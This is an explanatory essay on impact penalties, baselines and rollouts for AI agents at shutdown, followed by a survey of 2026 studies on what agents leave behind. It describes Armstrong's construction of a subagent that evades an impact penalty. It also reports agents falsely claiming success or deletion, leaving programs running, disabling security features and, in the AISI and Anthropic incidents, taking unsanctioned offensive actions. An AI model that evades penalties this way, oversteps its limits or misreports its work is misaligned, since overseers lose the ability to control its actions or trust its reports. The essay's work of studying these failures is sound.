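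Carey and Everitt say that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user. Taken literally, this would include undoing the engineer's belief that the monitor is essential. But an agent that had to undo every belief it had encouraged would need to keep trying to change people's minds after the owner had asked it to stop. A narrower rule could require the agent to tell the owner whom it had asked to do what, and leave the owner to talk to the engineer.

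## Whether a penalty can catch late harms and subagents

An impact penalty might spare an owner from having to define exactly what counts as a subagent, since a large monitoring bill is a change to the workshop whoever started the monitor. But a penalty applied at the end of an episode covers only what the measurement can show by then. Many published penalties also measure what the agent itself could do, which may stay the same while a subagent does damage.

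### Harm that is not yet visible

In the ten-step example, the episode ends at step 10 and the neglected machine fails at step 15, so a penalty based on the number of broken machines is zero at step 10. A designer who knows about wear can measure it directly, and one who doesn't can simulate what happens after the episode and apply the penalty to the result. The simulation has to run for at least five more steps to show the breakdown. The missing delivery would show up after two steps, and the monitor's growing bill after one.

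In an inaction rollout, the simulated agent does nothing from the chosen moment on. The designer runs one simulation from the actual state and another from the baseline, and bases the penalty on the difference between the two futures. Other people have to keep acting in both simulations. If the owner were left out, nobody would run the machine after step 10, so it would stop wearing out and the breakdown would never appear.

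Turner and colleagues show how much a rollout can change a penalty. Their agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 20 − 19 = 1.

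In the rollouts, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Its auxiliary goal is worth 20 if it disabled the switch, because it is still running at the end, and 0 if it waited, because it has been shut down. The penalty rises from 1 to 20 because the comparison no longer counts a second chance to disable the switch.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that this misses anything that happens afterwards. A single comparison can also come too late. Suppose a serviced machine lasts fifteen steps and the simulated owner never services it again. By step 30 the machine is broken whatever the agent did, so a comparison at that step finds no difference. The paper's alternative takes a weighted average over all later steps:

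rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V(0) + γV(1) + γ²V(2) + …)

Here V(k) is the value of the state k steps into the simulation. A loss that begins after k steps and never ends counts at γᵏ times its full size. With γ = 0.95, a permanent loss counts at about 77% if it begins after five steps and about 0.6% if it begins after a hundred. Steep discounting can therefore give distant harm as little weight in the penalty as it has in the agent's own objective.

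### Three baselines and a vase

The penalty also depends on which baseline the designer chooses:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, but had taken all its earlier actions.

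*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares baselines using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the starting-state baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because the vase was whole at the start. But the same baseline also led agents to take the customer's sushi off the belt. Researchers call this interference, which means preventing changes that would have happened without the agent.

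Under the inaction baseline, the vase would already be broken, so the agent is penalised for every step that it stays whole. In the experiments, many of the penalised agents collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing its own effects to get closer to the baseline in this way is called offsetting. An agent without any penalty did almost perfectly on the same task, so the penalty caused the breakage.

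The stepwise baseline removes the motive for offsetting. The agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt, and from the next step on the baseline includes a rescued vase. But without rollouts, it misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too, so the agent is never penalised for the damage. A rollout from the moment the agent puts the vase on the belt would show it breaking.

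Turner and colleagues ran attainable utility preservation with each baseline. Besides the off-switch and vase tests, they used one in which a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent shouldn't stop it.

| Baseline | Leaves the off switch working | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Leaves the pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction, with rollouts | Yes | No | Yes |
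| Stepwise, without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One of these results may depend on details of the set-up. Agents with the starting-state baseline did leave the switch alone in a similar off-switch test in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

Another limitation of the stepwise baseline for an episode-bounded agent is that it works only if the designer applies the penalty at every step. If the designer applies it once, at step 10, the comparison covers only what the agent did at step 10, because the baseline already includes everything it did in the first nine steps. A single penalty on the final state therefore needs the starting-state or the inaction baseline.

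### When an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline with rollouts passes every test in the table, but none of these tests includes an effect that the agent ought to undo. An agent that is about to stop usually has several such effects. Suppose it starts the monitoring program at step 3, and the penalty measures the owner's monitoring bill over the following twenty steps, at 0.5 a step. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10λ at step 3 for the future bill. At step 10 it can stop the program, but it would lose one step of earnings. Stopping doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and if the penalty covers changes in either direction, it adds another 10λ because doing nothing would have left the program running. The agent therefore leaves the program on.

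Under the inaction baseline, a penalty applied only at the end is 10λ if the monitor is still running and zero if the agent has stopped it. The agent therefore gives up a step of earnings to stop the monitor whenever λ is above 0.1. In this case, the owner wants the agent to offset its effects.

Lindner and colleagues describe how Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for this possible harm when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Designers therefore face a trade-off between a baseline that makes the agent clean up after itself but may also make it undo its task, and one that prevents it from undoing its task but gives it no reason to clean up.

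Krakovna and colleagues propose using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the result. The agent would earn a reward for every state in which the task is still complete, so it would lose more by breaking the rescued vase than it would gain by reducing the penalty. It would still have a reason to close the door, because it earns no reward for leaving the door open.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to make the agent accept other harm that comes with it. Many tasks have no finished state to reward because the agent earns its reward gradually, as the machine's operator in the workshop does. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes a task also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

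A designer could weaken the last objection by giving the reward once, whenever the episode ends, so that an agent that has finished its task loses nothing by stopping early. But if the reward depends only on whether the vase is whole at the last step, the agent can put the vase back on the belt just before the episode ends. It then gets the reward and only a small penalty, because the vase breaks soon afterwards, as it does in the baseline. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the reward only if the vase is still whole at the end of the simulation.

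Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that distinguishes the consequences of a task from the means of achieving it. The agent should leave the rescued vase alone, because saving it was the purpose of the task, but close the door, which it opened only to get out. With a diagram of what causes what, the designer could forbid the agent to undo anything that follows from the goal and allow it to undo the rest. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a definite goal.

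*Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a less ambitious compromise in which the agent compares a plan for a limited number of steps with doing nothing for the same number of steps. The agent then has a reason to undo temporary effects within that window, but none to reverse what it did long before. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting is often useful and rarely very harmful. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. This favours short episodes, since cancelling the monitor after seven steps probably upsets nobody, while removing a machine after seven years could close the workshop.

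### What the simulation has to get right

In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agents that used rollouts had perfect models of small boards and looked nine steps ahead. In a real workshop, the model has to be accurate for as long as the harm takes to appear. It needs to represent how bearings wear, when the customer expects the goods and whether the owner reads the monitoring bill. If any of these is missing, the two simulated futures look the same and the agent receives no penalty.

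Somebody also has to choose whose model to use to calculate the penalty. Naiff and Goel warn that if an agent uses its own model, it has an incentive to change that model so that its actions seem to have little effect. The owner could run the simulation separately, but the agent may know about dangers that the owner doesn't. If only the agent has noticed a crack in the machine's casing, the owner's simulation will show the machine still working at step 15.

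Errors in the model can also influence what the agent does. Krakovna raises this in a comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post about a related penalty that allows only listed kinds of change. Effects that are hard to model go unpunished, so between two methods that do the same damage, the agent has an incentive to choose the one whose damage the simulation misses.

A very accurate model creates the opposite problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment even an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather. If the penalty compares two exact futures, every action appears to have a huge effect, and the agent does nothing. They suggest comparing probabilities instead. The agent's walk across the yard may move a storm from one day to another without changing the chance of a storm on any given day, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Skipping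 the service still adds to the penalty because it makes a breakdown by step 15 much more likely.

The rollout also needs a safe meaning for "doing nothing". If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means crashing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes how this can hide other damage. On a winding road, the car would crash if the driver did nothing at any point, so an agent with the stepwise baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An agent that controls a cold store could ruin some of the food without penalty, because all of it would spoil if the agent stopped. The designer could use a different default, such as following the road or holding the temperature steady, but would need to work one out for each kind of task.

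Lindner and colleagues also object that a rollout based on inaction can't represent a plan with several parts. In such a rollout, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. This objection is weaker at the end of an episode if the owner is about to switch the agent off. The agent will then do nothing, so an inaction rollout is a forecast of what happens next. If the agent was driving at step 10, the forecast correctly includes a crash.

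A world in which the agent has done nothing since the start is harder to imagine. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* includes the objection that people whose agent did nothing would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. In the workshop, the owner would hire an operator after ten idle steps, so if the agent had done nothing, somebody else might have run and serviced the machine.

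### A subagent that acts while the agent does nothing

Even with a perfect model, some penalties fail if the agent can build another agent. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Appendix*, one of a series of posts on subagents and impact penalties. A robot in a long corridor earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on. The teleporters stand for any way of becoming very powerful.

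To keep the robot away from the teleporters, the designer adds an auxiliary goal of reaching a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot is penalised for any change in its ability to reach the button. It starts two moves from a teleporter. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter. The penalty works as intended because the robot's ability to reach the button never changes.

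Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot from materials within reach:

1. The first robot builds the subagent while staying two moves from the teleporter, so it pays no penalty.
2. It then does nothing. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero.
3. The subagent walks into the teleporter and goes straight to the blue button.
4. The first robot gets its reward.

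The plan is worthwhile if walking to the button would have taken three turns longer than building the subagent. It leaves a very powerful robot in the corridor, and the penalty never rises above zero.

This happens because attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing. Its stepwise baseline counts whatever is already under way as what would have happened anyway, so once a subagent is running, the agent can avoid further penalties by doing nothing, even while the subagent empties the owner's bank account.

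A separate weakness is that the measure covers only what the agent itself could achieve. It leaves out the subagent's abilities, and the subagent can control the agent's measured abilities. In Armstrong's example, the subagent could disable the first robot but promise to carry it to the red button in two turns if the first robot ever asked. The first robot would never ask, but its measured ability would stay the same.

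Changing only the measure isn't enough to catch subagents. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, a subagent defeats even a penalty based on the state of the whole world. When the agent does nothing, the actual state is the same as the baseline state, so the difference between them is zero under any measure.

According to Naiff and Goel's summary of agent-relative measures in general, an agent can build a subagent to get round a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. Together, the agent and its subagent can do at least as much as the agent alone, so a limit on the agent's losses also limits the pair's. A limit on the agent's gains doesn't stop the pair from becoming more powerful.

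This seems to help with late harm, since a broken machine is a loss. But Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent can do great damage while keeping all its own options. For example, an agent with access to a warehouse of spare machines could wreck the owner's machine and still do every job it could do before.

### Whether rollouts close the loophole

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna objects that nobody should expect a stepwise baseline without rollouts to catch a subagent, because it misses every delayed effect. With rollouts, the simulation of what follows the subagent's creation includes the subagent's actions. If the subagent achieves any auxiliary goal, the agent incurs a penalty for creating it. The designer could even add an auxiliary goal that rewards every state except the one just before the subagent existed, and almost anything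 the subagent did would achieve that goal.

Armstrong replies that the agent would be penalised only once, since it could then do nothing and avoid further penalties. Because the designer has to set λ low enough for the agent to do something useful, creating a carefully designed subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job.

*(In)action rollouts* goes further and describes how a subagent could evade the penalty for its own creation. That penalty depends on what the agent could achieve if it did nothing for a while and then pursued an auxiliary goal. The agent will never actually do this, so a subagent that knows the agent's policy can distinguish this hypothetical from the agent's real behaviour. If the agent seems to be pursuing an auxiliary goal, the subagent keeps the result equal to the baseline. If the agent gives a small signal that it isn't, the subagent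 acts without this constraint.

Krakovna doubts that a subagent could match the baseline for every goal and every delay unless it did nothing. The dispute remains open, but the two forms of the loophole require very different abilities from the subagent. Without rollouts, a few lines of code are enough, because any program that keeps running after the agent goes idle incurs no penalty. If the penalty uses rollouts, the subagent has to recognise a hypothetical case and respond to it precisely. The workshop's monitoring program can't do that, so with a rollout of one step the penalty would begin to count its effects.

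The construction also depends on the agent gaining from limiting itself. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces this incentive to penalties calculated from the actions available to the agent. If the agent gives up some of its options, its measured power falls, and it can let a subagent use those options instead. A penalty that depends only on states gives it no such incentive. However, Armstrong cautions that a lost option can also be described as a change of state. A robot that can no longer walk south is equivalent to one in a state where walking south does nothing. The designer therefore has to make sure the state description doesn't reintroduce the agent's options.

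### Penalties that do not depend on who acts

The most direct reply to Armstrong's construction is to compare the whole world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a subagent then doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty. Even if the agent does nothing after building one, the penalty still counts the subagent and its effects, because the baseline contains neither.

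Naiff and Goel describe a penalty of this kind that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017. It uses billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty applies if these differ from what they would have been without the agent. A workshop version could include the machine's condition, the bank balance and what each customer is owed. The monitoring bill would count towards the penalty whether the agent ran the monitor itself, hired another company to run it or persuaded an engineer to keep restarting it, so the designer wouldn't have to decide which of these is a subagent.

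However, such a penalty also penalises the agent for what people choose to do. If the agent moves a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, the agent is penalised because the vase would have been whole without the agent. This gives the agent a reason to keep people from reacting to its work. In the workshop, an owner who used the machine's earnings to expand the business would increase the penalty if the simulation ran that far. The agent could lower the penalty by making the earnings harder to spend.

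*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* calls this tendency to control other people's effects "clinginess", and tries to remove it by penalising the agent only for its own effects. But the agent can avoid that penalty by getting people to do the damage. The post finds no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for personal reasons without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Krakovna suggests in reply that an agent penalised for people's reactions might avoid influencing people rather than restrain them, because restraining them is also a large effect. That would be safer, but an agent that avoided influencing its owner would also be less likely to mention a worn bearing.

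The designer still has to say which features matter and how much, which is some of the work that impact penalties were supposed to save. The agent isn't penalised for a harm that affects none of those features. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will change the planets' orbits significantly within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The inaction baseline also gives the agent a motive to undo the task again, so the designer has to add a reward that protects the result.

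Short episodes make some of this easier. After ten steps, the workshop without the agent is fairly easy to imagine, few people rely on what the agent did, and most of what it might undo is recent. But a short episode doesn't shorten the simulation that has to follow it. If the machine were going to fail at step 500, the designer would have to simulate the 490 steps after the episode, both with and without the agent's work, before the penalty could include the breakdown.

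## What current AI agents leave behind

An owner deciding how far past the episode to simulate needs to know roughly what agents leave undone. Most tests of AI agents don't help, because they check whether the task succeeded and then discard the test machine. A few studies from 2026 examine the machine after the agent has stopped. They test language models that can run commands, edit files and use other software. The studies found every kind of leftover described in the workshop example, but they provide much less evidence about why agents leave them.

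### Repairs without clean-up

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve system administration jobs, such as restoring power to a server or recovering a database. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each a language model paired with a program that lets it run commands, and gave each configuration three attempts at every job. The agent had full control of the machines, usually for 30 minutes. The researchers then froze the machines and checked their state.

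Functional checks tested whether the service worked again, and durability checks tested whether the repair would survive a restart. Clean-up checks tested for outdated settings, leftover software and records that still listed an incident as open.

| Kind of check | Passed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Clean-up | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

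Different jobs have different checks, so these figures don't follow the same repairs through three stages. Agents attempted each of the twelve jobs 54 times, but only two jobs have any clean-up checks. One involves Slurm, a program that shares out work among a group of computers, and has eight clean-up checks per attempt, of which agents passed 188 of 432, or 44%. The other involves Pelican, a system for sharing scientific data, and has one check per attempt, which agents passed only once. Eight-ninths of the clean-up checks come from the Slurm job, and a different pair of jobs could have given a very different result.

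The Pelican job comes from a real incident at a university computing centre. After someone rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the one on record, so users couldn't get their data. The better attempts fixed this and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left the incident marked as open. Anyone who relied on that marker would think the fault still needed attention.

Whether the low clean-up figure reflects carelessness depends on what the instructions asked for. The paper doesn't print the instructions for either job, and the InfraBench task collection on Hugging Face doesn't include them. The paper's task list describes the Pelican job as including closing the incident, so the agents may have known to do it. But the checks were hidden from them, and Gao and colleagues note that benchmark instructions seldom spell out everything operators require. Models of very different ability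 nearly all failed the same check, so an unclear requirement seems at least as likely an explanation as carelessness.

Other leftovers were more dangerous than an outdated marker. In a repair to a storage system, an agent could fix the visible fault but leave in place a hidden setting that slows recovery. Fifteen of the 18 configurations had a problem with hidden settings in at least one attempt. In a network repair, agents could change the running system without saving the change, so the fault might return at the next restart. Two configurations switched off a security feature throughout a storage system to get past a single obstacle. An owner who only checks that the service works won't find these latent risks.

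### Wrong records and reports of success

Errors in office records can be even harder to find, because a wrong entry may look like a right one. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) had six models carry out 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental and hospital record systems. The models worked from screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. After each run, the researchers checked the files, databases and answers against what the task required and allowed.

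They ran each task once with instructions written by experts. Converted from percentages into numbers of runs, the results were:

| Model | Finished correctly | Failed but left everything in order | Reported success but got something wrong | Failed and left unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
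| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Twenty-four of the 168 runs ended with something wrong, and in 19 of those the agent reported success. Some errors were wrong answers that changed nothing on the machine, but others were lasting. In one run, an agent added a new dental patient, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the wrong insurance number. A clinic that trusted the report might not discover the mistake until it tried to claim payment.

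GPT-5.4 left no errors behind, but it finished only one task. It resembles the simulated agents whose impact penalty was so large that they stopped moving. The Claude models were far more useful but left a few errors, so an owner would have to weigh the value of their work against the effort of checking it. With only one run per task, the smaller differences between models may be due to chance. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier.

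### Programs that keep running

InfraBench and LegacyWorld both use a fresh machine for every attempt, so a forgotten program can't run for long. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead kept agents running day and night for two weeks in February. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat account and permission to run commands. Twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

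One researcher tried to get an agent called Ash stuck in an endless task. The researcher first asked it to keep checking its files for recent changes until it found none. Ash waited about three minutes, found that the files were stable and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check to a file and to monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete". Neither script had a stopping condition, so both were left running on the machine, whose owner hadn't made the request.

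When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly predicted that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. But it left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. The question was hypothetical, though, and nobody asked Ash to stop the scripts.

In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, designed a system for coordinating their work, and then cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The news site The Decoder had reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days. With the corrected figure, it is an example of agents ending a process that had no set end.

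Storage can also fill up without any program running out of control. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember their conversations, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly. The agents hadn't told the owner that their storage was filling up.

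Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and didn't try to measure how often they occur. They also ignored some of the security advice for the software, which isn't meant for several users at once. Their examples show that a short request can leave a program running indefinitely, but an owner can't use them to estimate how many such programs to expect.

### Promises the agent doesn't keep

Ash also made promises it couldn't keep. After it named a researcher in a public post without permission, the researcher demanded bigger and bigger concessions. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server, but only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop replying, then replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. Ash agreed to stay after its owner told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone.

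The agent had also told the researcher that it had deleted its record of the names. It had removed them from its permanent files but could still use them because it had access to the earlier conversation. In a separate case, Ash reset its local email program to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to set up the program again by hand. Someone who relied on either report would have stopped looking for the information.

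In these cases, Ash promised or claimed something that its tools couldn't deliver. A business agent may also break a promise because keeping it costs money. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores the model on how much money it has at the end. Andon Labs has reported cases in which a model promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it.

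An unpaid refund looks like the case of the workshop agent that takes money for a delivery and sends nothing, but it is weak evidence that a model ignores events after its episode, because the model may be ignoring a cost that falls on somebody else. The refund was due during the year, so the model would have saved money by not paying it even if the test had continued for another year. A longer test would give the model a reason to pay only if disappointed customers later bought less or demanded their money back. Otherwise, the score would have to include what the business owes its customers.

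### Inheriting unfinished work

A false report of success can also mislead the next agent. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of having an agent take over programming work that another agent had wrongly submitted as complete.

The researchers first gave tasks from two existing benchmarks to agents based on three inexpensive models. DeepSWE tasks require changes to a collection of program files, while Terminal-Bench tasks can involve a whole machine. The researchers kept attempts that an agent submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. They excluded attempts that stopped because of a technical fault or changed nothing that mattered. Two people also checked that each attempt was a serious effort and that the tests matched the request. This left 198 examples of unfinished work from 111 tasks.

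Five other agents then attempted the same tasks in two conditions, starting from the original files or machine in one and from what the earlier agent had left in the other. They didn't see the earlier agent's history or any warning that its attempt had failed. The request, hidden tests, tools, and limits on time and spending stayed the same, and only the starting point changed. Because each agent is compared with itself on the same tasks, differences in task difficulty can't produce the gap between the conditions.

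The results on DeepSWE were:

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Difference in percentage points | Failed attempts with exactly the same tests still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 88.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 58.9% |
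| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 72.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the agents did 20.6 to 34.9 points worse, although that part of the study covers only 21 tasks. The inherited machines there included installed software and running QEMU instances, which are programs that imitate a whole computer.

The drop is surprising because the inherited DeepSWE work was nearly finished. Half the examples already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents could also have discarded the earlier work and restarted from the original files, but none did. In failed attempts, they kept 86% to 99% of their predecessor's lines.

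Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agents used the earlier changes to judge what remained, instead of checking those changes against the request. Some correct solutions required changing a file that the predecessor hadn't touched. Agents changed such files in 40% to 48% of runs from a clean start but only 7% to 15% of runs from inherited work, even though they often opened the files.

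In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed eleven hidden tests. It inspected the work and ran the package's own tests, which all passed, then submitted the package without changing a file. The same model had passed all eleven hidden tests when it worked from a clean start.

The study deliberately uses work that looks finished but is wrong. If most inherited work were correct, starting from it might save time overall, so the gap doesn't measure the average effect of taking over from an AI agent. It does show how much a false report of completion can hinder later agents, since they could often have done the whole job themselves.

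A full history of a failed attempt may not help whoever takes over. Li and colleagues describe Recovery-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents take over after a failure. More information about the attempt sometimes made recovery harder. An owner who wants a usable hand-over would probably do better with a short list of what someone has checked and what is still missing.

### The later cost of AI-written code

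Evidence from a company's own software is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted, or undone, didn't rise.

If the share of changes that are reversed stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals also doubles. That may be worthwhile for the firm, which also gets twice as much work. But the measure doesn't count code that is hard to maintain or faults that nobody has found. It also leaves out many known faults, because developers often fix a small mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

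The reversal rate could miss much of the inherited work in SWE-Residual. A change that passes 98% of its tests is useful, so a developer who found the remaining fault would have good reason to fix it rather than reverse the change. The reversal rate could then stay flat while the time spent on corrections grew. The two studies are therefore compatible, especially since SWE-Residual includes only failures, while the firm's changes also include successes.

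A better measure of maintenance would record how much time people spend on each piece of code after its author has finished. Another approach, which Li and colleagues also mention, is to give an agent a series of requests on the same program, so that its early choices can make later work easier or harder. This would detect a shortcut that initially passes every test but doubles the work of the next change.

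### Incidents outside the test machine

Researchers in the studies above could delete the test machines afterwards, but that doesn't help when an agent has contacted outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had such an incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

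Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the investigation found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute knew of no real-world harm. But switching off an agent doesn't withdraw code it has already sent to a project, so people outside the institute may still have to deal with it.

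Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package could harm anyone who installed it, even after the test was over.

The longest known delay in detection involved a smaller action. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models took unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access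 for its internal evaluations.

Two months is long enough for an outsider to act on false information. If an investigator had followed up the tip, stopping the model wouldn't have corrected it. Someone at Anthropic would have had to find the tip in the records and tell the police it was false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that checks a model's actions as they happen. If a model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests for similar problems. Both measures should shorten the time before someone notices a problem.

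These cases differ from a forgotten monitoring program because the agents actively did something harmful. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the four security incidents misaligned but narrow. The models pursued only the exercises they had been set, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, and considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are better evidence of how long effects can last than of how often agents cause them.

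### Why agents leave things unfinished

A score that ends with the episode could explain why agents leave these problems behind, but so could unclear instructions or a failure to notice the harm. An agent that leaves a monitoring program running might be ignoring harm that its score doesn't count, might think the owner wants the program, or might have forgotten starting it.

How a test is scored can't settle this. InfraBench counts clean-up towards the final score, so an agent that knew this and wanted the highest score would have cleaned up. But the agents couldn't see the checks, and their habits came from earlier training. If that training had rewarded them as soon as a service worked, they might stop at the same point on InfraBench, even though its score also includes clean-up.

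Several observations suggest that unclear instructions are a cause. Ash stopped checking its files when the request included a stopping point, but started endless scripts when there was none. In the same project, an agent asked to check its email and reply when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. Its owner eventually solved this by telling it to answer only unread messages. These comparisons are informal, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

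LegacyWorld provides a more controlled test of instructions. Reintjes and colleagues compared instructions from experts with ones that a language model wrote after watching a recording of an expert doing the task, keeping the required result and the checks the same. With the generated instructions, the number of correct runs fell from 78 to 53 out of 168, but the number that left something wrong hardly changed, from 24 to 22.

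Better instructions therefore helped the agents finish tasks but did not make their mistakes rarer. Both sets of instructions described how to do the job, and neither told an agent to stop what it had started or to check for unwanted changes, so an explicit request to clean up might still make a large difference.

Much of what happened in SWE-Residual is best explained by agents failing to notice missing work. They do worse when they inherit unfinished work than when they start afresh. A short horizon can't explain this, because the missing work is part of their own task and they are scored on the same hidden tests either way. The agents seem to have accepted a false picture of what remained to be done.

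But an agent can notice a fault in inherited work, try to repair it, and still fail. GPT-6-Sol did this in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, while three of the other agents did so in at most 2 of 30 runs each. Some unfinished work is too hard for the agent, and neither a longer horizon nor a clearer request would fix that.

The security incidents also suggest that failure to notice isn't a complete explanation. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. In October, AISI reported a similar result from replaying its own incident. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The task seems to have outweighed the harm even when the model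 had good evidence of it.

An agent that doesn't care what happens after the episode would behave this way, and so would one that cares about later harm but gives the task more weight. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary how long outcomes keep counting towards the score and see whether the behaviour changes.

SWE-Residual changes the starting point, LegacyWorld changes the instructions, and the replays change what the model knows about its target. None of them changes whether a language-model agent's training gives value to what happens after the episode. Pardo and colleagues came closer with a hopping robot, which stopped throwing itself forward once its training gave value to what came after the time limit. But the robot was learning to maximise its own future reward, and nobody knows whether a language-model agent leaves a monitor running for the same reason.

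### Changing only the scoring horizon

Researchers could test this in a simulated version of the ten-step workshop. They would train several copies of one model on the same jobs. Each copy would act for ten steps, and the simulation would then continue without it to step 30. The copies would differ only in the last step at which the owner's costs still reduced the score.

Suppose, as before, that servicing the machine or stopping the monitor each costs the agent 1. The monitor costs the owner 0.5 per step after step 10, and an unserviced machine fails at step 15 at a cost of 20. Arranging the customer's delivery costs 2, and missing it costs 5 at step 12. A copy that had learned to maximise its score exactly would then behave as follows:

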